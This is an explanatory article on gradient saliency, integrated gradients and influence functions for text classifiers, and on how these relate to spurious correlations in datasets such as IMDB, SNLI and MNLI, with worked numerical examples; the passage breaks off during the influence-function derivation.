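# Gradient Saliency and Influence Functions for Text Classifiers: What They Show About One Prediction and About a Dataset

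## What is a local explanation, and what is a correlation across a dataset?

Gradient saliency and influence functions are methods for explaining a machine-learning model's output. Researchers have applied both to text classifiers, programs that read a text and choose a label for it from a short fixed list. Gradient saliency scores each word of the text for its effect on the output, while influence functions score each training example. Both start from one prediction on one text. Many people who use them, though, want to know whether the training data as a whole contains an accidental regularity, such as a word that nearly always comes with one label, and whether the classifier has learned it instead of the intended skill. The central question is how far one can determine this from evidence about single predictions.

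### Two tasks, five datasets and a little machinery

Most of the evidence comes from two tasks. One is sentiment classification, in which the program decides whether a film review is positive or negative. IMDB, which Andrew Maas and colleagues released in 2011, holds 50,000 labelled reviews, half of them positive, according to its documentation, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*. SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews, about 67,000 of them for training. Wang, Singh and colleagues took the sentences for *GLUE* (2018) from the treebank that Socher, Perelygin and colleagues published in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013).

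Natural language inference is a harder task, in which the classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral toward "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

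Those sentences come from the instructions for SNLI, a set of 570,152 sentence pairs introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). About 2,500 online workers were shown photo captions and asked to write one true, one possibly true and one false sentence for each. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeats the procedure to create MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs in ten genres, from telephone calls to government reports. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduces HANS, an evaluation set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. It is designed so that a classifier that relies on the surface resemblance of the two sentences gets half of the pairs wrong. Researchers still use these datasets. For example, *Lost in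 Inference* (2024) evaluates large language models on SNLI and MNLI.

A text classifier splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each, a vector of several hundred numbers. It then uses its parameters to compute a probability for each label from these vectors. BERT, the Google language model used in much of the research up to 2022, has on the order of a hundred million parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model does on the labelled examples. The loss for one example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

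A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in some set, that measure how fast an output rises or falls as that number changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters to adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient saliency instead uses the gradient of a prediction with respect to the embeddings. Influence functions use parameter gradients, combining those of a training example with those of the prediction under study.

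### Three questions about an "8/10"

IMDB's labels come from the star ratings reviewers gave on the website. A review with 4 stars or fewer out of 10 counts as negative, one with 7 or more counts as positive, and the labelled part of the collection leaves out everything in between. Some reviewers also typed their score into the text, so a review that ends with "8/10" is almost certainly labelled positive.

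Such a feature may correlate with a label in the data, the trained model may rely on it in general, and it may have decided one particular prediction. People often confuse these three possibilities. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them, and the ratings show why that matters.

A dataset-level correlation is a statistical association between a stated feature and the label, measured over all examples. Nobody needs a model to find one. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, counted 486 training reviews in IMDB with a phrase from a group made up mostly of high scores, and 98.8% of them were positive. Of the 429 reviews with a low score, 96.8% were negative. Two statistics recur in work of this kind:

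- The odds ratio is the odds of a label among examples with the feature, divided by the odds of that label among examples without it.
- Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label that comes from learning whether the feature is present: I(Z;Y) = Σ p(y,z) log [p(y,z) / (p(y) p(z))], summed over the labels y and the two values of z, present and absent.

Odds ratios and mutual information can give very different impressions of the same feature. Based on Friedman and colleagues' counts and the full training half of 25,000 reviews, a high score in a review has an odds ratio of about 83 for the positive label, which is a very strong correlation. But its mutual information with the label is below 0.02 bits out of a possible 1, because some 98% of reviews do not contain a high score.

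Model reliance is the degree to which changing a feature changes the model's predictions across inputs. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and then altered the rating in each of 100 test reviews. Deleting the rating flipped 9% of the predictions. Replacing it with ten minus the original flipped 34%, and inserting the most misleading rating (1 in a positive review, 10 in a negative one) flipped 38%. So the model relies on ratings, but 62 of the 100 reviews kept their predicted label even with a rating that contradicted the text. The small effect of deletion suggests that the other words were usually enough.

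Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) first reported the ratings problem in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, which includes an example of a single prediction. Their classifier, a larger relative of BERT with 95.9% accuracy on IMDB, read a review that praised the film's "outstanding acting abilities" and ended with 7/10. Changing the 7 to a 4 turned the prediction from positive to negative, though the praise was unchanged. The rating was decisive in that review but not in many of the reviews that Pezeshkpour and colleagues altered, even though the correlation existed in their dataset and their model generally used it. A classifier that read only the first hundred words of each review would miss a rating at the end, but the correlation in the dataset would be just as strong.

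A local explanation accounts for one prediction on one input. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) put 46 of its 50 papers in this category, though it selected for work that justifies predictions. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a local explanation more strictly, as a simple model that closely approximates the classifier on all inputs within a set distance of the given one, whereas a global explanation must do so over the whole region relevant to the task. A list of word scores fits the stricter definition only loosely, but it too describes the model's behaviour at or near one text.

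Influence functions are local explanations even though they score every example in the training set, because the scores concern one output. A different test review would produce a different ranking. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) lists the 2017 paper by Koh and Liang, which brought influence functions to modern machine learning, among the local methods.

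A local explanation can also be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, whether or not people find it plausible. In the review that Ross and colleagues edited, a highlight on "outstanding acting" would look sensible to any reader, but a faithful explanation would have to feature the 7/10 prominently. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because no method may realistically be able to meet a yes-or-no standard.

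### Which correlations are shortcuts?

"Shortcut", "artifact" and "spurious correlation" mean much the same thing, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues give a usable definition. Let f(x) be 1 if text x has some feature and 0 if it does not. Let D be the distribution that produced the training examples, and D* the ideal distribution for the task people want the model to learn. The feature is a shortcut if f(x) correlates with the label in D but not in D*. Drawing examples from D* is usually too expensive. The nearest substitute would be to have well-trained experts label a careful sample of the texts the model will receive in use.

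The clearest example comes from natural language inference. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI, where always guessing the most common label gets about 35%. It could do this because of how workers wrote the hypotheses. When asked for a false sentence, they often used a negation, so "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same kind of clue in hypotheses written by language models.

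A shortcut can be a property of a sentence pair as well as a single word. One example is lexical overlap, the share of words in one sentence that also occur in the other. High overlap is correlated with entailment. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training data that fit the rule "if all the hypothesis's words are in the premise, answer entailment", and 261 that break it. The rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words.

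The film ratings are harder to classify. An "8/10" goes with a good opinion both in IMDB and elsewhere. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count it as a shortcut because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from prose that does not state the answer. A company that only wants its reviews sorted correctly would call the rating good evidence. The definition therefore depends on D*, and researchers disagree about how to choose it.

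In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the broadest view, arguing that no single word should carry any information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their example is "amazing", which can be negated or used sarcastically, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. With two labels, each should have probability 0.5 given any one word.

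They also model how real data depart from this ideal. Suppose a person collecting examples discards, with probability r, those in which a word appears with the "wrong" label. The probability of the favoured label given the word is then 1/(2 − r), which is 0.5 when r is zero and two thirds when r is one half. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this probability, but it makes the deviation from 0.5 easier to detect. By their statistical test, a very large number of words in SNLI are artifacts, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "near".

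Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats quite different correlations alike. In a dataset whose reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive sentiment. But in the sentence "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the sentiment the same, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes it. Eisenstein would focus the effort on words like "pizza", which correlate with the label even though changing them should not affect it.

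He uses a small artificial grammar to show that whether a word predicts the label is separate from whether changing the word would change the label. If negated and plain sentences are perfectly balanced, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, yet changing either one reverses the sentiment. Real language is almost never balanced this way, so nearly every word will correlate with the label to some extent. Identifying which correlations could make a model unreliable requires knowledge of the task.

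Other papers separate spurious from genuine features differently. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, asked annotators whether a word would, all else being equal, be a determining factor in the label. "Wonderful" meets this test, but "Spielberg" does not, even if critics like his films. Two annotators agreed on 96% of the words. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that affect it but cannot determine it alone, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. Negation is a likely example of the second kind, because "not" is a poor reason to answer "contradiction", but a model that ignored it would perform badly.

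Eisenstein's view is more useful for finding shortcuts in practice, because if almost every frequent word counts as a shortcut, the term no longer helps to decide what to fix. Gardner and colleagues are still right that a model can score well by relying on the word "amazing" without having learned what negation does. On either view, a statistic can establish that a correlation exists, but calling it a shortcut also requires a judgement about the task.

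### What each family of methods was built for

Saliency methods, such as integrated gradients, and influence functions were designed to explain single predictions. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if a training example had more or less weight. Odds ratios and mutual information measure correlation across a dataset. As Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out, these measures do not involve a model, so they cannot establish that a model exploits the correlations they measure. Testing whether a model relies on a feature requires altering that feature across many inputs, or collecting counterexamples, which contain the shortcut but have a different label from the one it suggests. Half of HANS consists of such counterexamples.

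Researchers disagree about whether local methods can do more than explain individual predictions. Friedman and colleagues describe the methods' output as "local, qualitative hints" that don't measure how strong a correlation is. The review *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) predicts that as local evidence accumulates, it will yield insight into a model's general tendencies. This would first require the scores to be faithful for individual predictions, which depends on how the methods compute them.

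## How do gradients and integrated gradients score the words of a text?

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its weights explain its output completely, because raising input j by one unit always changes the output by the weight w_j. A neural network has no such fixed weight for each input number, but its output is approximately linear close to any one input, and the gradient gives the weights of that approximation.

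Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this fact to explain image classifiers. Let S be the network's score for one class and x₀ the image. For images x close to x₀,

S(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w is the gradient ∂S/∂x at x₀.

The method ranks pixels by the absolute value of w, the slope of the score with respect to each pixel. Where this value is large, a small change to the pixel has a large effect on the score. The calculation takes little compute because a single backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, gives the slopes for all pixels at once.

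In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) took the gradient with respect to the words' embeddings, because an embedding can be changed slightly and a word can't. They trained three recurrent networks, an older type of model that reads a text word by word, on sentences from film reviews. In "I hate the movie", the word "hate" scored high for all three networks.

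The scores were misleading for a longer sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The simplest network had high scores only in the second clause, yet it correctly classified the whole sentence as very negative and classified "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive. Its prediction must have depended on the first clause, where the scores were low. Li and colleagues concluded that gradients at a single point may be too rough a guide to a highly non-linear model.

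### One number per token

The gradient contains several hundred slopes for each token, one for every dimension of its embedding, and a user who wants to highlight words has to turn them into one number. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a token has the two-dimensional embedding e = (−1, 0.5) and that the gradient there is g = (0.3, −0.4). Four common reductions give four different scores:

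| Reduction | Formula | Score | What it measures, to a first approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | Σ\|g_j\| | 0.7 | Largest change in output, per unit of ε, if each dimension may move by up to ε |
| L2 norm | √(Σ g_j²) | 0.5 | Largest change in output, per unit of ε, if the embedding may move a distance ε in any direction |
| Mean | (1/d) Σ g_j | −0.05 | Change in output if each of the d dimensions rises by 1/d |
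| Gradient times input | Σ g_j e_j | −0.5 | Output now, minus output if the embedding shrank to zero |

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the L2 norm of the gradient g determines how much a small nudge to the input can change the output. A small nudge δ changes the output by about g · δ. Among nudges of length ε, the change is largest when δ points in the same direction as g, and it is then about ε times the L2 norm of g.

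The mean is the hardest of the four reductions to justify, because positive and negative slopes cancel and there is no reason why raising every dimension of an embedding together should correspond to a change in meaning. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trace all four reductions through earlier work and find that Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the mean.

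The L1 and L2 norms are unsigned, so they measure how sensitive the output is to a token but not whether the token supports the predicted label. If a classifier has two labels and a single output score, the gradient for "negative" is the gradient for "positive" with its signs reversed, so an unsigned score highlights the same words for either label. Gradient times input is signed. A positive score means that shrinking the token's embedding towards zero would lower the output, and a negative score means the opposite.

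This difference can make two compatible explanations look contradictory. Bastings and colleagues show a film-review sentence in which the token "eastwood" has the highest score by the L2 norm and the lowest by gradient times input. These scores would confuse a developer who wanted to know whether the model associates certain names with a label. They are compatible because the output is sensitive to the token and the token counts against the label. The same is true of the toy token above, which has an L2 norm of 0.5 and a gradient times input of −0.5.

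### Saturation, and an average along a path

Signed or unsigned, a score that depends on the slope at one point fails wherever the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a minimal example with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z), a standard building block of neural networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. So f rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

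Text classifiers can saturate in much the same way. Suppose a review contains five very positive phrases, and any three are enough to push the predicted probability close to 1. A small change to one phrase will hardly alter the output, so all five could get gradient scores near zero.

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the slopes along a path instead of taking the slope at its end. The user picks a baseline b, a reference input that stands for missing information, and moves in a straight line from b to the real input x. For token i, with embedding xᵢ and baseline embedding bᵢ, the score is

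IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢ f(b + α(x − b)) dα

where ∇ᵢ f is the gradient with respect to token i's embedding, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. All the tokens move together. The dot product then adds up the contributions of the dimensions, so each token gets a single signed number.

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the point on the path is 2α. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying it by the distance from the baseline, 2 − 0, gives a score of 1.

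Computers replace the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced steps:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1, …, m

With m = 1 and a baseline of zero, this approximation equals gradient times input. Software usually treats the slope at the corner as 0. Under that convention, the score in the example is 0.75 with 8 steps, 0.9 with 20 and 0.98 with 100.

### What the axioms guarantee

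It is hard to test a scoring method by experiment, because a strange score may reflect a strange model. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore argued from axioms, properties that any acceptable method should have. Three of them matter most here:

- Completeness: the scores of all the tokens add up to f(x) − f(b).
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature has a non-zero score.
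- Implementation invariance: two networks that produce the same output for every possible input have the same scores, however different their internal structure.

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance. Completeness holds in the example, since the score and f(2) − f(0) are both 1. Sensitivity follows from completeness, because if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature must account for the whole change in output. The plain gradient fails the sensitivity test at x = 2, but it satisfies implementation invariance because a function's slope doesn't depend on how the function is implemented.

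The function f = ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) shows how signed scores add up. Its output is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (3, 1). Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, the output stays at zero for the first half and then rises. Integrated gradients give 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂, which add up to 1, the real change in output. Gradient times input gives 3 and −1, which add up to 2, twice the real change.

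*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. If the model's output is 3.1 for a review and 0.1 for the baseline, a token with a score of 1.5 accounts for half of the difference. But completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, which can be divided among the tokens in many ways.

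How integrated gradients divides the change in output among the words depends partly on its use of a straight line from baseline to input. Every smooth path between the two yields scores that satisfy completeness and implementation invariance, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) relies on this fact to propose a curved path. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with identical roles and values.

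Averaging over several paths can satisfy the same axioms as integrated gradients but produce different scores. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" compares integrated gradients with the Shapley–Shubik method on the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method changes the variables from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and averages over every order, which gives each a score of ½. The paper calls preferring either result somewhat subjective.

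In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the whole family of methods. They find that every method depends on assumptions, and they recommend that researchers publish the reference point, the path and the other choices along with the scores.

### Which baseline?

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline. Text has no obvious equivalent. They suggest setting all the embeddings to zero, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings of small norm, so a zero vector should represent a word with no importance. They acknowledge that a text of zero vectors is not a valid input. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in scores computed from a zero baseline and suggested that zero may not suit word embeddings.

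Other common baselines use padding or mask tokens. Padding tokens fill up short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. Mask tokens replace hidden words, which BERT learned to predict before it was trained as a classifier. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask token because it replaced every kind of word during that training, while the padding token's embedding is untrained and may happen to lie closer to some words than to others.

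Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by xᵢ − bᵢ, so a word whose embedding is very close to the baseline tends to get a small score even if the prediction depends heavily on it. A token identical to the baseline always gets a score of zero.

A mask is the best-justified baseline when masks appeared throughout the model's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses integrated gradients with a mask baseline on a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked positions and so has learned to treat a mask as missing text. The usual chatbot-style model, which predicts the next token from the previous ones, has no mask token and never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing text. BERT classifiers are an intermediate case, because masks appeared in their first round of training but usually not when they were trained to classify.

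Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend checking that the model's output for the baseline is close to zero. If a sentiment classifier gives a text made only of padding a 0.9 probability of being positive, the word scores for a review with a probability of 0.99 add up to only 0.09. They would show only why the classifier rates the review slightly more positive than padding, which is probably not what the user wanted to know.

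The last choice in building a baseline is which tokens to replace. Models add markers at the start and end of a text. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), which studies models that read both text and images, keeps these markers and the prompt template in its baseline and replaces only the user's words with padding. If the markers were replaced too, they would receive part of the total score.

### Which output, and how many steps?

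A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. With two labels and a single logit z, the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). At z = 5 the probability is 0.993 and the slope is 0.0066, so the gradient of the probability is about 150 times smaller than the gradient of the logit. Every token's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so switching from the logit to the probability doesn't change how the plain gradient ranks the words, or how gradient times input ranks them.

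With integrated gradients, words can rank differently depending on whether the scores are for the probability or the logit. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p), which varies along the path and peaks at 0.25 where the classifier is undecided. Scores for the probability therefore mostly reflect the part of the path where the prediction switches, while scores for the logit also include the parts where the classifier is nearly certain.

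With three labels, as in natural language inference, the choice between taking the gradient of the probability or of the logit can matter even for a plain gradient, because a word can raise the probability of "entailment" merely by lowering the logit for "contradiction". Simonyan and colleagues used raw class scores (logits) for this reason when they generated images typical of a class.

The number of steps is easier to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the scores should add up to f(x) − f(b), so if their total is off, more steps are needed. Some recent work uses very few steps. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* uses 8, which would miss a quarter of the total in the saturation example. The check can reveal that the sum is too coarse, but it can't detect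 a poor baseline.

The scores also add up to the change in output only if the user sums each token's dimensions with their signs. Liu and colleagues instead take the L2 norm of each token's integrated gradients, which makes every score positive, so their scores no longer add up to that change.

### Points on the path that are not words

The vector halfway between the baseline and the embedding of "good" usually isn't the embedding of any word. The classifier learned from real embeddings, so its gradients at such points may have little to do with how it treats real text.

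Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to keep the path near real words. Their procedure starts at the word, selects one of its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, and adjusts that neighbour's embedding so that its value in every dimension lies between those of the word and the baseline. It repeats these steps until it has enough points. For BERT on SST-2, the average distance from a point on the path to the nearest real word fell from 0.302 to between 0.173 and 0.249, depending on how the procedure chose neighbours.

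The method reportedly scored better than ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, measured by how much removing or keeping the top 20% of words changed the prediction. The exception was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on IMDB. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) leaves the method out of its comparison because the method's advantage on RoBERTa was inconsistent.

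Sequential integrated gradients move one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding and leave the rest of the text intact. This keeps most of the input realistic, but it changes what the scores mean. Because only word i moves, its signed score must equal f(x) minus the output with that word masked, which a user could also get by running the classifier twice. The scores of different words no longer have to add up to f(x) − f(b).

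In large language models, the unrealistic part of the path can dominate the result. Liu and colleagues asked which words led a Llama model to predict that a person was "liberal". The plain gradient highlighted "Columbia", but integrated gradients from a zero baseline highlighted the first few tokens of the text. They then plotted the slopes along the path. Near the baseline, where the input was almost empty, the slopes were large enough to outweigh the rest of the path in the average, and they fell mostly on the earliest positions, a known quirk of how these models distribute attention.

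The problem varies from model to model. In the same paper's tests of next-word prediction, integrated gradients did worse than gradient times input on both Llama models and about equally well on two Qwen models. On one Gemma model, they did better than every other method at translation, but not at predicting the last word of a passage. These models are not text classifiers, and the results are little evidence about BERT, but they show that averaging gradients along a path does not always improve the scores.

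### SmoothGrad, relevance propagation and newer variants

To reduce noise in the gradient, SmoothGrad adds small random vectors to the embeddings, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results, giving (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εₖ) over n copies. *GrAInS* (2025) compares SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and integrated gradients on language models, and finds integrated gradients the most reliable for choosing which tokens to use in steering a model's behaviour. SmoothGrad does not fix saturation. In the one-input example, every input within 0.1 of x = 2 is still in the flat part of the function, so adding noise of that size leaves the average slope at 0.

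Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network. At each layer, a rule divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, until the whole score has reached the input tokens. The rules use differences over larger steps instead of slopes, which avoids the problem of flat regions. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote the two-input function above as two different networks with identical outputs. Relevance propagation gave the inputs different scores in the two networks, which violates implementation invariance.

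Whether this is a defect depends on the question. How the network is wired should not matter to someone who wants to know how the output depends on the words, but it might matter to someone studying the internal computation. Relevance propagation is also closer to gradient methods than its description suggests. According to Sarpong and Commey, one standard version matches gradient times input on ReLU networks without constant terms. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes recent versions for transformers, the family that includes BERT and today's large language models, as gradient times input with hand-made changes to the backward pass.

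Most newer forms of integrated gradients change the path or the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses a path that adds the broad patterns of an input before the fine detail. The paper presents this mainly as a method for images, but it also tests the method on BERT-size classifiers for SST-2 and IMDB, with 500 test examples. The method did no better than the ordinary straight-line path in three of four cases.

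*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes a better-founded change. It computes separate scores at each step of generation, along a path from the model's internal state without the prompt to its state with the prompt. Completeness still holds, so the scores at each step add up to the effect of inserting the prompt. This suits models that generate text in stages, but it doesn't help with a BERT classifier, which produces its label in one pass.

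### What a score means

A plain gradient score is the rate at which the classifier's output changes as one token's embedding begins to move, with the rest of the text held fixed. How far the embedding can move before this rate becomes inaccurate depends on how sharply the classifier's function curves. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show that in a single-layer network the gradient can change by at most a constant times the distance moved, and that the constant grows with the curvature. Replacing one word with another usually moves the embedding a long way, so the gradient may not predict the effect.

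The integrated-gradients score of token i is the part of f(x) − f(b) that accrues through the token's embedding while all the embeddings move together along a line from b to x. It does not measure the effect of deleting the word. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, x₂ correctly gets a score of zero for this line, yet setting x₂ to zero while x₁ stays at 1 would change the output from 1 to 0.

Both kinds of score apply only to the text they were computed for, and quite different functions can produce the same scores for the same input. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. One question was whether Charles Oakley had played more minutes than Robert Parish, and the scores showed "charles" as a reason for predicting a yes-or-no answer. They took this as a sign of an undesirable correlation. But the score shows only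 that, for this question, integrated gradients attributes part of the change in the model's output from a baseline of zeros to the embedding of "charles". To find out whether the name went with yes-or-no questions in the training data, one would have to count how often they occurred together.

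## How do influence functions trace a prediction back to training examples?

Gradients and integrated gradients relate a prediction to the classifier's input and treat the trained classifier as fixed. But the classifier learned its parameters from training examples, and a developer who sees "charles" highlighted may want to know which examples are responsible. The most direct way to find out is to measure an example's leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the prediction when the classifier is retrained without that example.

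Measuring every training example's effect on a prediction by retraining without it takes one training run per example. For IMDB's 25,000 training reviews, at ten minutes a run, that would take about 174 days. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to estimate all of these effects from a single trained model. They adapted influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that earlier researchers had mostly tried on very small problems, such as a 1980 study with 24 observations and 10 parameters.

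### From a small change in weight to a change in loss

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the model has parameters θ. Training on n examples looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), in which every example has a weight of 1/n. Removing an example takes its weight all the way to zero. Koh and Liang start with a much smaller change, because calculus can predict its effect from the trained model alone. They add a tiny extra weight ε to one example z, so that training would minimise

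R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The minimum then moves from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ, and three steps lead from there to the test loss:

1. At a minimum every slope is zero, so ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
2. The slope of R was zero at θ̂, so after a small move Δ it is about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which measures how fast the slopes change as the parameters move. The other term is about εg, where g is the gradient of the loss on z at θ̂. So HΔ + εg ≈ 0, and the parameters shift by Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹g.
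3. By the chain rule, the loss on a test example changes by about g_test · Δ, where g_test is the gradient of that loss. This equals −ε g_test · H⁻¹g.

Koh and Liang's influence score is the rate of this change, −g_test · H⁻¹g. Removing the example means setting ε to −1/n, so the estimated leave-one-out effect on the test loss is

(1/n) g_test · H⁻¹g

Papers use opposite signs for influence scores, which often causes confusion. Koh and Liang's score estimates how the test loss changes when a training example is given more weight, so a helpful example, one that lowers the loss, has a negative score. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, reverse the sign. They also compute the test loss for the label the model chose, even if it is wrong. A positive score then means that removing the example should make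 the model less confident in its prediction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, also use the reversed sign, which is easier to read because examples with positive scores support the prediction and those with negative scores oppose it.

In the formula, the gradient g is large when the model fits a training example badly, so outliers and mislabelled examples tend to have a lot of influence. The dot product is large when the training example and the test example would move the parameters in the same direction. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters.

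Suppose a simple classifier has two weights, one for "good" and one for "8/10". "Good" occurs in 20% of the training reviews and "8/10" in 1%, they never occur together, and the classifier is equally unsure about all of these reviews. The curvature for "8/10" is then one twentieth of the curvature for "good", because changing its weight affects the loss on fewer reviews. So if a training review and the test review share "8/10", this adds 20 times as much to the score as if they share "good".

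### A worked example with five numbers

A simple example is a model with one parameter θ, fitted to the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ̂ = 4. At θ̂, the gradient for a value z is 4 − z, and the Hessian is 1.

The gradient for the value 10 is −6, so the formula predicts that removing that value will shift θ by −6/5, or −1.2. The mean of the other four values is 2.5, so the actual shift is −1.5.

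Now take a test value of 8. Its loss is ½(4 − 8)² = 8 before the removal and ½(2.5 − 8)² = 15.125 after it, a rise of 7.125. The test gradient is −4, so the estimated rise is −4 × −1.2 = 4.8. The same calculation for all five values gives:

| Value removed | Estimated change in test loss | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | −2.72 |
| 2 | −1.6 | −1.88 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −0.97 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 7.13 |

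The estimates rank the values correctly but are too small. For the value 10, the estimate is too small by 2.325. Of this, 1.2 is because the formula underestimates the shift in θ, and the other 1.125 is because it treats the test loss as a straight line when the real loss curves upwards.

Both errors shrink as the dataset grows. One example's weight is 1/n, so the shift it causes is roughly proportional to 1/n, while the terms the formula leaves out are proportional to 1/n². With 500 values that average 4, removing a 10 shifts the mean by −6/499, and the estimate is −6/500. The estimated rise in the test loss, 0.048, is within 0.4% of the real one.

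A large dataset doesn't reduce the error in the same way when we remove a group of examples. With 100 copies of each of the five values, removing all the 10s would still shift the mean by −1.5, and the 100 estimates would still add up to −1.2.

### What the formula requires

The derivation holds under three conditions. The loss must have second derivatives. It must also be strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction, so that H has an inverse and there is only one minimum. Finally, training must have reached that minimum, because the second step assumes that the slope of R is zero at θ̂.

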